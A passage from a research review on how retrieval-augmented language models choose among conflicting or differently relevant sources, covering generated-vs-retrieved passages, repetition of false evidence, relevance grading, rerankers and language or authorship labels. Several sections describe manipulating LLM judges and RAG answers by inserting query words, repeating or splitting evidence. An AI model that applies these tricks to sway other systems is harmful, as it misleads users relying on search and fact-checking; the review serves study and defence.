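In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied conflicts between a passage retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. Their questions had known answers, unlike those in ConflictingQA. They kept only questions for which exactly one of the two passages led the model to the correct answer, and they made the passages about equally long.

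The models strongly favoured the generated passages, even when these were wrong. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91% of questions correctly when the generated passage was right, but only 18% when the retrieved passage was right. It had answered every question in this second group correctly when it saw the retrieved passage alone.

To test whether models prefer generated passages because these match the model's own answer, the researchers selected questions for which that answer differed from both passages. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B still followed the generated passage in 62 to 73% of cases and the retrieved one in 13 to 27%.

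Similarity to the question was a better explanation. On one set of questions where the generated passages were wrong, their word overlap with the question averaged 0.37, compared with 0.18 for the retrieved passages. The models favoured the generated passage more as the gap in similarity grew.

This is again a correlation. The researchers tried to manipulate similarity directly, but found it hard to get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it. They also noticed that more similar passages often supported their answers more directly, while less similar ones required the reader to recognise synonyms or draw inferences. Relevance and clarity are therefore confounded here, as they are in Wan and colleagues' edits.

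They had more success with completeness. Retrieval systems usually cut documents into pieces of fixed length, which may begin or end in the middle of an argument. The researchers had a model write longer passages, cut these to the length of the retrieved ones, and selected questions for which the cut and uncut versions were about equally similar to the question. They measured preference with the score

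(G − R) ÷ (G + R)

where G and R are the shares of answers that match the generated and retrieved passages. On the Natural Questions where the generated passage was wrong, GPT-3.5's score was 0.75 with complete passages, which means it followed the generated passage about seven times as often as the retrieved one. When the generated passage stopped early, at the end of a sentence, the score fell to 0.49, or about three times as often. Cutting it in mid-sentence made almost no further difference.

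So a model's preference can change considerably while similarity stays nearly the same. Cutting a passage short may remove some of the support for its answer, so completeness is partly a matter of information. The effect was smaller on another set of questions, from TriviaQA, where the same cut lowered GPT-3.5's score only from 0.64 to 0.58.

Similarity between a claim and a piece of evidence predicts the evidence's effect on a model much less well when the evidence comes from the open web. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 5,490 pairs, each matching a fact-checked claim with a piece of evidence, mostly from web searches. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B one piece of evidence at a time and measured how far it moved the model towards the verdict the evidence supported. Word overlap between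 claim and evidence correlated only weakly with this movement. On ConflictQA, an older and partly machine-written dataset, overlap was the best predictor for supporting evidence.

This result doesn't directly contradict Wan and colleagues, because Hagström and colleagues measured shared words, which were also a fairly weak predictor in ConflictingQA, and did not report embedding similarity. They also gave the models no competing evidence in the context. But the result suggests that the clear effects found with artificial passages shrink on real pages, where many properties vary at once. Hagström and colleagues did confirm that references to outside sources make little difference. The models used evidence from fact-checking sites more, possibly because these sites discuss the claim directly and in assertive language.

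### New information against repetition

Paraphrasing a document adds no information, so a model that chooses by information content should be no more persuaded by evidence when it also reads a paraphrase of it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* with short pieces of false evidence. They first recorded a model's own answer, such as 23 episodes in a season of *Chicago Fire*, and then gave it evidence for a different answer, such as 15. The model could choose its original answer, the new answer or "uncertain". The table shows how often models chose the new answer on Natural Questions.

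| Model | One sentence (%) | Same sentence three times (%) | Sentence and two paraphrases (%) | Three sentences with added detail (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 48.0 | 80.9 | 87.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 71.3 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 59.9 | 76.1 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| ChatGPT | 75.2 | 72.8 | 86.8 | 84.2 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |

Paraphrases persuaded every model more than extra detail did. For GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, even word-for-word repetition worked much better than detail. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of questions. On those questions, a single sentence persuaded GPT-4 49% of the time and Claude 59%, so detail helped both models somewhat. The added details, such as the title and date of the first episode, made the evidence more specific but gave little reason to believe the number 15.

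In a setup closer to real search results, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer, either different web documents or paraphrases of a single one. All four changed their answers more often with paraphrases. For example, Qwen3-32B changed its answer on 73.7% of questions with paraphrases, compared with 67.3% with different documents, and the Gemini 2.5 model did so on 75.6%, compared with 63.7%.

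However, when an answer did change, it took fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama-3.1-70B, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. When the context already contained one document for each side, repetition had less effect, and Llama responded more to different documents, though smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases.

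A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents came from the web. This may confound the comparison, because Tan and colleagues found that models favour generated text. The different documents may also have been less convincing. Naphade had language models grade the documents as strong, medium or weak, based on features such as citations or expert testimony, and 75% were graded weak. The experiments did not use these grades because they were too subjective, so GroupQA can't show whether strong evidence beats weak evidence, although the paper raises the question.

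Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided both problems by repeating identical tables of invented facts. A government agency gave one value and a social media user gave another. Most of the 13 open models initially favoured the agency. Showing the user's table twice shifted the models' preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 then favoured the user's value. When the second copy carried another user's name, the shift was 34 points. But when they showed the table once with both users' names at the top, the shift was only 6 points, and the models kept favouring the agency.

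A second report of the same fact adds information if it comes from another, independent person, but not if it is a copy from the same person. The models nevertheless responded mainly to the copy. They were forced to choose without step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason before answering might do better.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, compared the effect of adding text with the effect of dividing the same text into more records, using 138 questions from ConflictingQA. They measured the probability that a model gave to the answer a text supported, as opposed to the other answer. One comparison lengthened a page extract from 40 to 160 words. Another presented the same 160 words as four separate records instead of one. The table shows the gain in this probability in percentage points.

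| Model | 120 more words from the page | Same words split into four records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2.9 | 10.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.5 | 25.2 |

Adding content helped, unlike Wan and colleagues' "more information" edit, probably because these words came from a page arguing for the answer, while Wan and colleagues' added sentences had to be neutral. But splitting the text helped more, even though it added no new information. The same was true for three of the four models on a second set of claims. Since RAG systems routinely cut pages into pieces, a long page that contributes four pieces may gain an advantage over a short page that contributes one, even if the short page has better evidence.

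### What the model already believes

Wan and colleagues told models to use only the two paragraphs, so their answers would reflect the evidence rather than their prior beliefs. Such instructions seem to work well. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), researchers gave eight model configurations, including versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a document that contradicted the right answer and told them to answer only from it. The models followed the document in 95 to 99% of cases.

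In other settings, prior beliefs matter more. Li and colleagues measured the strength of a belief by asking a question in seven different wordings and grouping the answers that agreed:

S = Σ (nᵢ/7) log(nᵢ/7)

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. If all seven agree, S is 0, the maximum. If six agree and one differs, S is about −0.41. The stronger the belief, the more often a model kept its own answer. GPT-4, which had strong beliefs about many of the Natural Questions, kept its answer half the time when a single sentence contradicted it.

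Documents may influence larger models less. Naphade measured how much documents changed the probability of "Yes" in ten open models and fitted a curve to the results. The curve falls from 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 for one with 70 billion, though results vary a lot between model families. The paper also gives a far smaller figure for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.0074, but this seems to be the change in its average probability, in which shifts towards "Yes" and "No" cancel out. The model changed its answer on 12% of questions, which would be surprising if documents barely affected it.

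A claim's plausibility also matters. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models' views on 12 health claims, varying the quality of the evidence and the authority of its source. The models changed their views little on clearly false claims and more on claims that were exaggerated or too absolute, but Llama 3.3 70B shifted more on the false claims than Qwen3.5-9B did on any kind of claim. When the evidence was weak, the models still shifted more if its source was more authoritative.

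### Does substance count with newer models?

Nobody appears to have repeated Wan and colleagues' edits on the flagship models of 2026. Newer experiments on repetition mostly used small or medium-sized open models, and the experiments that come closest to testing substance in stronger models did not involve retrieval.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models judged legal cases while other models argued the two sides. The researchers gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the original case. They ran eight head-to-head trials, using GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 as the advocate with each of four judges, and the advocate with the summary won more often in all eight. The benefit was larger for GPT-4o, probably because GPT-5.1 could produce more of the arguments itself. Both advocates could write fluently and on topic, so the judges must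 have responded at least partly to the substance.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that longer replies backed by evidence were more persuasive to both people and language models. Adding references did not make paragraphs more persuasive in ConflictingQA, but there Wan and colleagues had Claude Instant insert them without changing the paragraph's content. The edited version looked more scholarly but made the same case. A reply backed by evidence usually makes a better case, and a model may respond to that even if it ignores the reference itself.

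## Do models judge relevance by meaning or by shared words?

The paragraphs that won Wan and colleagues' contests resembled the question, but the resemblance could be in meaning, wording, or both. A simpler test tries to separate the two. Researchers take a single passage that cannot answer a question and ask a model to grade its relevance before and after they add the question's words to it. For example, pasting "When did the Forth Bridge open?" into the card-game page would add no information about the railway bridge. If the grade rises, the added words must be the reason.

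Search researchers already use language models as cheap substitutes for human assessors, so the errors matter in their own right. Most of the experiments use questions and web passages from the Deep Learning Track of TREC, a search evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its human assessors graded passages from 0 to 3:

- 3: the passage is dedicated to the question and contains the exact answer
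- 2: it has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the question
- 0: it has nothing to do with the question

TREC counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant. A page must contain an answer to get either grade, so "relevant" here is closer to informativeness than to topical relevance. The page with the date would get a 3, the description of the bridge a 1, and the page about the card game a 0.

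### Grading ordinary passages

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 tracks. Each passage had ranked in the top ten for at least one of seven search systems. Human assessors had labelled 33% of the passages relevant. The table shows the results for five of the stronger models with the simplest prompt, which only described the scale. The last column is an estimate from the other figures.

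| Model | Accuracy (%) | Passages labelled relevant (%) | Of these, relevant according to humans (%) | Non-relevant passages labelled relevant (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 32 | 69 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 73 | 53 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 61 | 49 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 66 | 63 | 49 | 48 |
| Command-R+ | 49 | 84 | 39 | 77 |

Four of the five models labelled far too many passages relevant. The fifth, GPT-4o, labelled about as many as the humans did, but it missed roughly a third of the ones they had chosen. When the prompt required GPT-4 to explain its grade, it labelled only 31% of the passages relevant and its accuracy rose to 78%.

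The passages that GPT-4o wrongly labelled relevant contained, on average, 81% of the question's words, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected and 74% for those it correctly accepted.

Some of these "errors" may be mistakes by the human assessors. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, had GPT-5.1 reason before grading passages from the 2019 track. The model gave a grade of 3 to 94 passages that humans had graded 0, and the researchers concluded that the humans were wrong about 89 of them. For a question about the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger, the assessors had given a 0 to a passage beginning "One slice of cheese instead of two."

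The researchers settled these disagreements themselves and were sometimes generous to GPT-5.1. For a question asking for an example of a monotonic function, they sided with GPT-5.1 on a passage that says a proportion grew "monotonically" from one election to the next. The passage seems to match a word in the question rather than answer it. Three of the five errors they attributed to GPT-5.1 involved acronyms. For example, it gave a 3 to two passages about bacterial molecules called LPS for a question about "lps laws".

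### Adding the question to a passage

Human labelling mistakes matter less when the passage clearly can't answer the question. Alaofi and colleagues made nonsense passages from 100 random words and selected real search results that both the assessors and the tested model had graded non-relevant. They then inserted either the whole question or its separate words into these passages.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of nonsense passages containing the whole question as perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often when the passages contained the question's words separately, or when the prompt was more detailed. Adding the question or its words raised GPT-4's grade more often for real passages than for nonsense, but usually only to a grade of 1. Most of the nine models were susceptible to some degree, though GPT-4o was highly resistant, especially with nonsense passages.

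The models were less susceptible to an added sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer, so they did not simply accept a passage's claims about itself. Models that agreed more with human labels on ordinary passages tended to be less affected by added words, but the relationship was imperfect (the correlation between agreement and error was −0.68).

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found almost no effect of this kind. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B on questions from the 2019 and 2020 tracks. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the unrelated passages with added question words, regardless of how many words were added or where. Llama's rate stayed below 6% in every variant except nonsense passages with keywords at the end, where it was 22%.

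The prompt can't explain the difference between the studies, because Tamber and Lin used the same simple prompt with which GPT-4 had been fooled. The choice of models explains part of it, since both studies found GPT-4o resilient and Tamber and Lin did not test the older GPT-4. Tamber and Lin also counted only grades of 2 and 3 as failures, while Alaofi and colleagues averaged the size of all errors, including a rise from 0 to 1. That rise may not even be an error, since a passage that quotes a question does seem related to it.

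The passages differed too. Alaofi and colleagues' real passages came from searches for the question, so many were probably on topic, while Tamber and Lin drew theirs at random from millions of web passages. Another experiment by Tamber and Lin suggests that this difference matters a lot. When they added the question to passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the grade rose to 3 in 46% of cases and fell in about 6%. For random passages, adding the question produced a grade of 3 in 0% of cases. At least for GPT-4o, shared words seem to make relevant passages look more relevant more than they make irrelevant passages look relevant.

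The form of the query also matters. When the query was a scientific claim to check, Llama gave a score of 2 or 3 to 40% of nonsense passages that contained the claim, versus about 1% or less for TREC questions. Adding a claim makes the passage assert something, while adding a question supplies no answer. The question prefix in Wan and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect.

### Adding an unrelated sentence to a good passage

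Tamber and Lin also reversed the test by adding a random, unrelated sentence to the start of passages that the model had graded highly. GPT-4o still gave 98% of these passages a 2 or 3, and 53% a 3. Llama gave 60% a 2 or 3, and 23% a 3.

The researchers describe this as a serious vulnerability, because the added sentence could be an advertisement or worse. GPT-4o gave 41% of passages a score of 3 when the added sentence was potentially hateful, compared with 63% when it was an ordinary sentence of similar length. However, these results are mostly evidence that the model judges relevance by content. The answer is still in the passage, and the scale explicitly allows a 2 for an answer surrounded by extraneous material, so only the 3s are clearly too generous.

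GPT-4o doesn't seem to weigh the unrelated material very sensibly, though. Adding a second unrelated sentence slightly increased the share of 3s, to 56%. A single unrelated sentence lowered the grade less at the start of the passage than at the end, where the share of 3s was 31%. A stricter prompt reduced the share of 3s from about 42% to 10% across all the variants, but GPT-4o's grades then agreed less with the human ones.

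### An answer without shared words

Adding the question's words to a bad passage shows that wording can influence a grade, but not whether a model recognises an answer in different words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested both. They added one of three sentences to the start of non-relevant passages:

- an answer that used none of the question's main words
- a sentence that listed those words without answering
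- the question itself

For the question "do goldfish grow", the answer said that "these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size". The second sentence said only that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appeared together as an example of word grouping.

The four small open models mostly gave passages with the disguised answer a 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. The researchers interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning without shared words. That may be too harsh, because an irrelevant passage with one answering sentence at the start fits the definition of a 2 quite well, and "orange cyprinids" is an odd way to describe goldfish. But a 1 is a mistake, since the passage does answer the question.

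The models differed more on the other two sentences. Gemma-3-4B graded the word list about the same as the disguised answer, and it graded most passages containing the bare question as perfectly relevant. Qwen-3-8B mostly kept its grade at 0 for the word list, and both Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B were fairly robust to the bare question. So some models of this size can tell an answer from a list of matching words, but others largely can't.

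Length also changed grades when the meaning stayed the same. Summarising a passage lowered its grade, while expanding it tended to raise low grades and sometimes lowered high ones. Switching between the active and passive voice made no systematic difference.

Translation is another way to remove shared words. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) added query phrases in eight languages to passages from the 2022 track. The table shows how often two open models overrated passages compared with the human labels.

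| Model | No addition (%) | English phrase (%) | Phrase in one of seven other languages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22 | 27 | 25–31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 38 | 30–36 |

Arabic and Thai phrases share few if any written words with an English question. Yet Arabic phrases raised Qwen's rate to 35%, nearly as much as English ones did, and phrases in several other languages affected GPT-OSS more than English ones did. The models therefore can't have been matching strings of letters. They probably recognised that the phrase meant the same as the question and treated this as a sign of relevance, even though the phrase answered nothing. The test was designed to attribute this mistake to shared words, but a model that judges by meaning can make it too.

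Vo and colleagues also added query variants (the same question in different words) and irrelevant text written to distract, but they report results only after a filter had tried to remove these additions. After filtering, overrating was 19–23% for GPT-OSS and 27–32% for Qwen with query variants, and 18–24% and 28–35% with distracting text. It is hard to tell how much of this the additions caused, because the study gives two different baselines for each model (19% and 22% for GPT-OSS, 23% and 26% for Qwen) and no result for unaltered passages after filtering. The filter also sometimes removed legitimate text. The evidence that variants and distracting text inflate grades is therefore fairly good for Qwen and weak for GPT-OSS.

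### Retrievers and rerankers

Retrieval models and rerankers, which select what a language model reads, are much easier to fool with shared words. Tamber and Lin ran the same tests on five dense retrieval models and four rerankers. The table shows how often an altered passage ranked first or, for the two language models, was rated 3.

| System | Question added once to a random passage (%) | Question added three times (%) | Unrelated sentence added to a relevant passage (%) |
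| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrievers | 0–7 | 12–20 | 3–10 |
| Rerankers | 2–13 | 16–29 | 0–7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 23 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because ranking first is different from receiving a 3. Ranking first with a retriever is harder, since the passage has to beat millions of others. But a passage may only need to rank in the top five to reach the context. Random passages with the question added three times reached the top five in 34–47% of cases for retrievers and 43–61% for rerankers. Larger versions of a model were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

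Retrievers also give a document a higher score when it uses the same form of a name as the question. Fayyaz and colleagues found this by comparing documents that both contained the answer but used different forms of a name, such as "US" and "United States".

Rerankers have a related problem with correct passages that share few words with the question. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, measured it with the word-matching formula BM25:

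D = highest BM25 score of any correct passage − highest BM25 score of any incorrect passage

D is negative when some incorrect passage matches the question's words better than every correct one. For example, D would be negative if the French page were the only correct document about the Forth Bridge, because the description and the road-bridge page share more words with the question than it does. The rerankers were generally good at finding the correct passage when D was high and made more mistakes when it was low.

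On Natural Questions, the best of six rerankers, GPT-4o, put a correct passage first for 85% of questions, compared with 46% for BM25. On a set of fact-checked claims with evidence from the web, GPT-4o scored 73% and BM25 66%, and all six rerankers agreed more with the BM25 scores than with the human labels. But a prompt written for fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score to 83%, and it then agreed more with the labels. Some of its apparent preference for shared words may therefore have come from the original prompt not making clear what kind of passage to find.

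Newer retrieval models can still be misled by shared wording. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) tested whether models could search 117,088 competition mathematics problems and find one that was equivalent to a given problem but worded differently. The test was deliberately hard because the collection also contained near-copies with different mathematics, such as a problem with one inequality sign reversed. When the rewording was heavy, neither Google's Gemini embedding model nor Qwen3-Embedding-8B ever ranked the right problem first in 500 searches. In at least 95% of failures, the top-ranked problem shared more wording with the query than the right one did.

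### From grading to choosing

A higher grade doesn't necessarily change which source a model chooses. If the card-game page rises from 0 to 1, it still ranks below the date page, which has a 3. If the description of the bridge rises from 1 to 3, it ties with the date page, and the model must choose between them on some other basis. Grading a source is also a different task from writing an answer. A model can't get the bridge's opening date from a nonsense passage, even if a grader might give that passage a 3. These experiments show that shared words can distort a judgement of relevance, but none of them measured citations, so they don't show how often shared words lead to a bad one.

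Comparing passages is closer to the choice a RAG model faces. Yu and colleagues also showed their four small models pairs of passages with different human grades, in both orders, and asked which was more relevant. The models chose the worse passage both times in only 4–10% of pairs, but in 24–45% their choice changed with the order. Even when one passage was among the best for its question and the other was non-relevant, nearly a third of the choices changed. Small models seem to miss a difference in quality more often than they prefer the worse passage.

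Models that see all the candidates at once do not simply rank them by shared words. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, had three models rank eight news articles on the same topic and compared the results with BM25 using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The average was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini agreed with BM25 on about 70% of pairs and Llama on about 60%, compared with 50% for random ordering. Even a model that judges purely by meaning would agree with BM25 to some extent, because relevant articles tend to share words with the query. These articles had no human relevance grades, so the experiment can't show whether the models were right when they disagreed with BM25.

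Rashid and Kellis did have correct answers, and they asked three recent models to pick the equivalent problem from the retriever's top ten. With Gemini's candidates, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of correct first choices from 12% to about 62% under light disguise, but only from 0% to about 3% under heavy disguise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached about 25% under heavy disguise, where the ten candidates included the right problem only 55% of the time. Asking it to reason first roughly halved this gain. One of its explanations described its choice as "a direct restatement", and the researchers suggest that reasoning may have biased it towards the most recognisable candidate. Some of the gains may also reflect memory, since Gemini did better on problems from famous competitions.

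The researchers repeated the experiment with records of simulated household tasks, this time without planting misleading near-copies. The aim was to find the same kind of task involving different objects. Reordering the retriever's top ten by shared wording alone had made the results worse or no better in mathematics. With the household tasks, it closed 26–36% of the gap between the retriever's first choices and the best possible choices from its top ten, while the language models closed 43–76%.

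## Can another property of a document override its relevance?

A model that cites the English page giving the Forth Bridge date, rather than the French page that also gives it, is using language to choose between two equally relevant sources. This probably helps an English-speaking reader. Citing the English description, which lacks the date, instead of the French page is a mistake. Researchers tend to call both choices a preference for English, but language overrides relevance only in the second.

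Most experiments on a document's language, author or publisher keep the content the same and change only one property, so they show that the property matters but not how much relevance it can outweigh. A few experiments do set such a property against relevance. In the ones that measured citations, models usually favored the more relevant document, though by less than they should have.

### Translating only the cited document

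Ki and colleagues tested the effect of language on six open models in four steps:

1. They took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each came with relevant English documents that people had found through Bing, 3.5 on average. They translated the documents into eight languages with Google Translate.
2. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a short report on each question from the English documents, citing a document for each sentence.
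3. Three other models each picked the document that best supported each sentence. The researchers kept a sentence only if at least two of them picked the document that o3 had cited, and if a separate classifier agreed that the document supported it. This left 792 verified statements.
4. They gave the tested model the question, the documents and one statement followed by an opening bracket, and checked whether the most probable next token was the right document's number. They then translated only that document and checked again.

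The score is

citation accuracy = statements where the right number is the most probable next token ÷ all statements

The question, the statement and the other documents stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from translating the cited document. All the documents are relevant, so this tests how a model chooses among documents that are equally on topic, although only one is the right citation for each statement. The table shows accuracy in percent for English and four of the eight other languages.

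| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.1 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 62.6 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 30.4 |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0 | 49.1 | 43.2 | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2 | 80.2 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.0 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 |

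Accuracy fell for every model in every language, by an average of about 8 points for Spanish and 24 for Swahili, which has far less text online for models to learn from. Most models cited least accurately when the right document was in the middle of the context, and the gap between English and the other languages was widest there for all six models.

### A preference for English or a harder task?

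A model might miss a translated document because it favours English, or because it has trouble matching an English statement to a text in another language. The matching problem is likely because o3 wrote the statements from the English documents, so a statement probably shares many words with the English version of its source and few with the translation. Ki and colleagues found that similarity between the question and the document can't fully explain the gap, but similarity between the statement and the document may matter more.

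One of their follow-up experiments helps to separate the two explanations. They translated all the documents, not just the cited one, so the context no longer contained any English document to favour. For Llama-3.3 70B, the average fall across the eight languages shrank from 14 points to 8. Across the six models, 57–78% of the average fall remained. Most of the original fall therefore seems to come from a harder matching task or from poor translations, and only the rest from competition with English documents. The researchers take the remaining fall as evidence that the preference for English persists, although the models had no English document to choose.

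Translation quality is hard to rule out as a cause of the language gap, because the size of the gap depends a lot on which system translates the documents. Within each language, automatic quality scores for the documents had almost no relation to citation accuracy. But when the researchers replaced Google Translate with the translation model TowerInstruct, Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy on French documents fell from 77.4% to 65.7%, although the quality scores for French were nearly the same. For Arabic, where the scores were much worse, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 21.1%.

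Some errors came from invalid output rather than from choosing the wrong document. When the researchers allowed only valid document numbers as output, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy in English rose from 67.4% to 82.5%, so it had often failed to produce a usable number. English still scored highest for all six models, but Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy in English fell to 51.0%. Removing invalid options can't turn a correct first choice into a wrong one, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

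### The language of the question

If models simply favoured English, they should also favour it for questions in other languages. Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write the statements in the question's language, using the translated documents. They then put the cited document in either English or the question's language, did the same for the other documents, and tested all four combinations.

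In 28 of the 48 pairs of model and language, accuracy was highest when the cited document was in the language of the question and the others were in English. So matching the language of the question or the statement helps a document most, and differing in language from the other documents seems to help as well. The effect was weakest in the largest model, Llama-3.3 70B, which did best with this combination in only two of the eight languages and scored similarly on all four combinations.

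The researchers also used questions and documents that people had originally written in the eight languages. Translating the cited document into English lowered accuracy in all 48 pairs. For Arabic questions, for example, Llama-3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 85.3% with the original document to 76.6% with the English translation. Because the English versions were translations, any translation errors counted against English.

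In all three experiments, the version of the document that o3 had used to write the statement tended to score higher, whether that was an English original, a translation or an original in another language. Models may be partly favouring a language, but they may also just be finding the text that most resembles the statement, which would explain all three results.

### A relevant document against an irrelevant one

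Ki and colleagues then tested whether a passage's language can outweigh its relevance. They chose 231 English questions with exactly one relevant passage from MIRACL, a collection of questions and Wikipedia passages. To each question they added a random passage that a search had returned for it but people had labelled irrelevant, so the irrelevant passages are often on topic. For "How long is the Omo River?", the relevant passage gives a length of 760 kilometres, while the irrelevant one describes the tributaries that form the river. When the relevant passage was in Korean and the irrelevant one was in English, models cited the irrelevant one.

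The table shows citation accuracy when both passages were in English, when only the relevant one was translated, and when only the irrelevant one was. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy among the eight languages.

| Model | Both in English (%) | Relevant one translated (%) | Irrelevant one translated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 94.4 | 91.3–97.4 | 96.1–97.4 |
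| Qwen-3 8B | 83.1 | 71.0–83.6 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Aya23 8B | 73.6 | 56.7–75.3 | 79.2–86.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 96.1 | 89.6–94.4 | 96.1–98.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 94.4 | 86.2–93.1 | 95.2–97.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97.4 | 92.6–96.1 | 97.8–98.7 |

Language affects which passage a model cites, even when only one of the two is relevant. Translating the relevant passage lowered accuracy in 41 of the 48 model-language pairs, raised it in 6 and left it unchanged in 1. Translating the irrelevant passage raised accuracy in 47 pairs and left it unchanged in 1.

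Ki and colleagues conclude that language influences citation more strongly than relevance does. They keep this claim in the version published at a 2026 machine learning conference, although they write more cautiously in its abstract that models "sometimes trade-off document relevance for language preference". Their results support only the cautious version. If language outweighed relevance, models would cite the irrelevant English passage more often than the relevant translated one, and accuracy would fall below 50%. The lowest accuracy was 56.7%, for Aya23 8B with Swahili, which the model doesn't officially support.

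The stronger models did not come close to that. Llama-3.3 70B fell from 97.4% to between 92.6% and 96.1%, which means it got 3 to 11 more of the 231 questions wrong. Its errors nearly tripled in the worst case, but it still cited the relevant passage more than nine times out of ten.

The pattern across languages is also puzzling. Spanish had the smallest average effect in the first experiment, yet here it was the worst language for three of the six models, including Llama-3.3 70B. Llama-3.1 8B did better with the relevant passage in Swahili than in English. Differences of a few questions can easily arise by chance. The 48 comparisons are also not independent, because they all reuse the same questions.

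The test also made relevance unusually easy to detect. The model didn't have to identify the passage that answered the question, because the prompt contained a finished statement based on one of them. A model writing its own answer might misread the Swahili passage, base its answer on the English one and correctly cite the English one. The difference in language would then have determined the answer before the model cited anything.

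In one experiment closer to normal use, Ki and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B write reports from retrieved news documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When they translated all the documents into English, the citations fully supported 34% of the sentences that needed them. When they left the documents in one language untranslated, the figure was 28% for Chinese, 23% for Russian and 13% for Persian. Citations seem to get worse when some sources are in another language, but this experiment can't show whether the model avoided those documents or used them and misunderstood them.

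Testing relevance against language gave similar results for questions in other languages. Accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant passage was in English and the irrelevant one was in the language of the question. When the relevant passage was in the language of the question, the language of the irrelevant one made little difference.

### Documents labelled as human or machine-written

Researchers can change a document's label without changing its text, which avoids the translation problem. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as written by a human or by a language model. They gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 500 questions from each of two collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which contains web search questions. Each question came with ten documents,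 only one of which contained the answer. The models wrote their own answers and citations, which is more realistic than filling in a citation number after a finished statement.

The researchers gave the relevant document one label and the other nine the opposite label, then swapped them. They measured the bias towards human authors as

bias = score with the relevant document labelled "human" − score with it labelled "LLM"

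where the score is citation precision or recall. In both cases the relevant document is the only one with its label. If models were simply drawn to the odd one out, the effect would be about the same in both cases and would largely cancel.

The bias was positive for every model and both question sets. It ranged from 5.4 to 18.2 points when the relevant documents were human-written and the others machine-written, or the reverse. It ranged from 3.3 to 14.8 points when all ten documents came from the same kind of author and only the labels differed. For the second case, with original human-written documents, the table shows recall, which here is the percentage of answers that cited the only relevant document.

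| Model and questions | No labels | Relevant "LLM", others "human" | Relevant "human", others "LLM" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 77.6 | 71.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 72.0 | 69.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 71.2 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Mistral, MS MARCO | 75.6 | 62.4 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3, MS MARCO | 70.0 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
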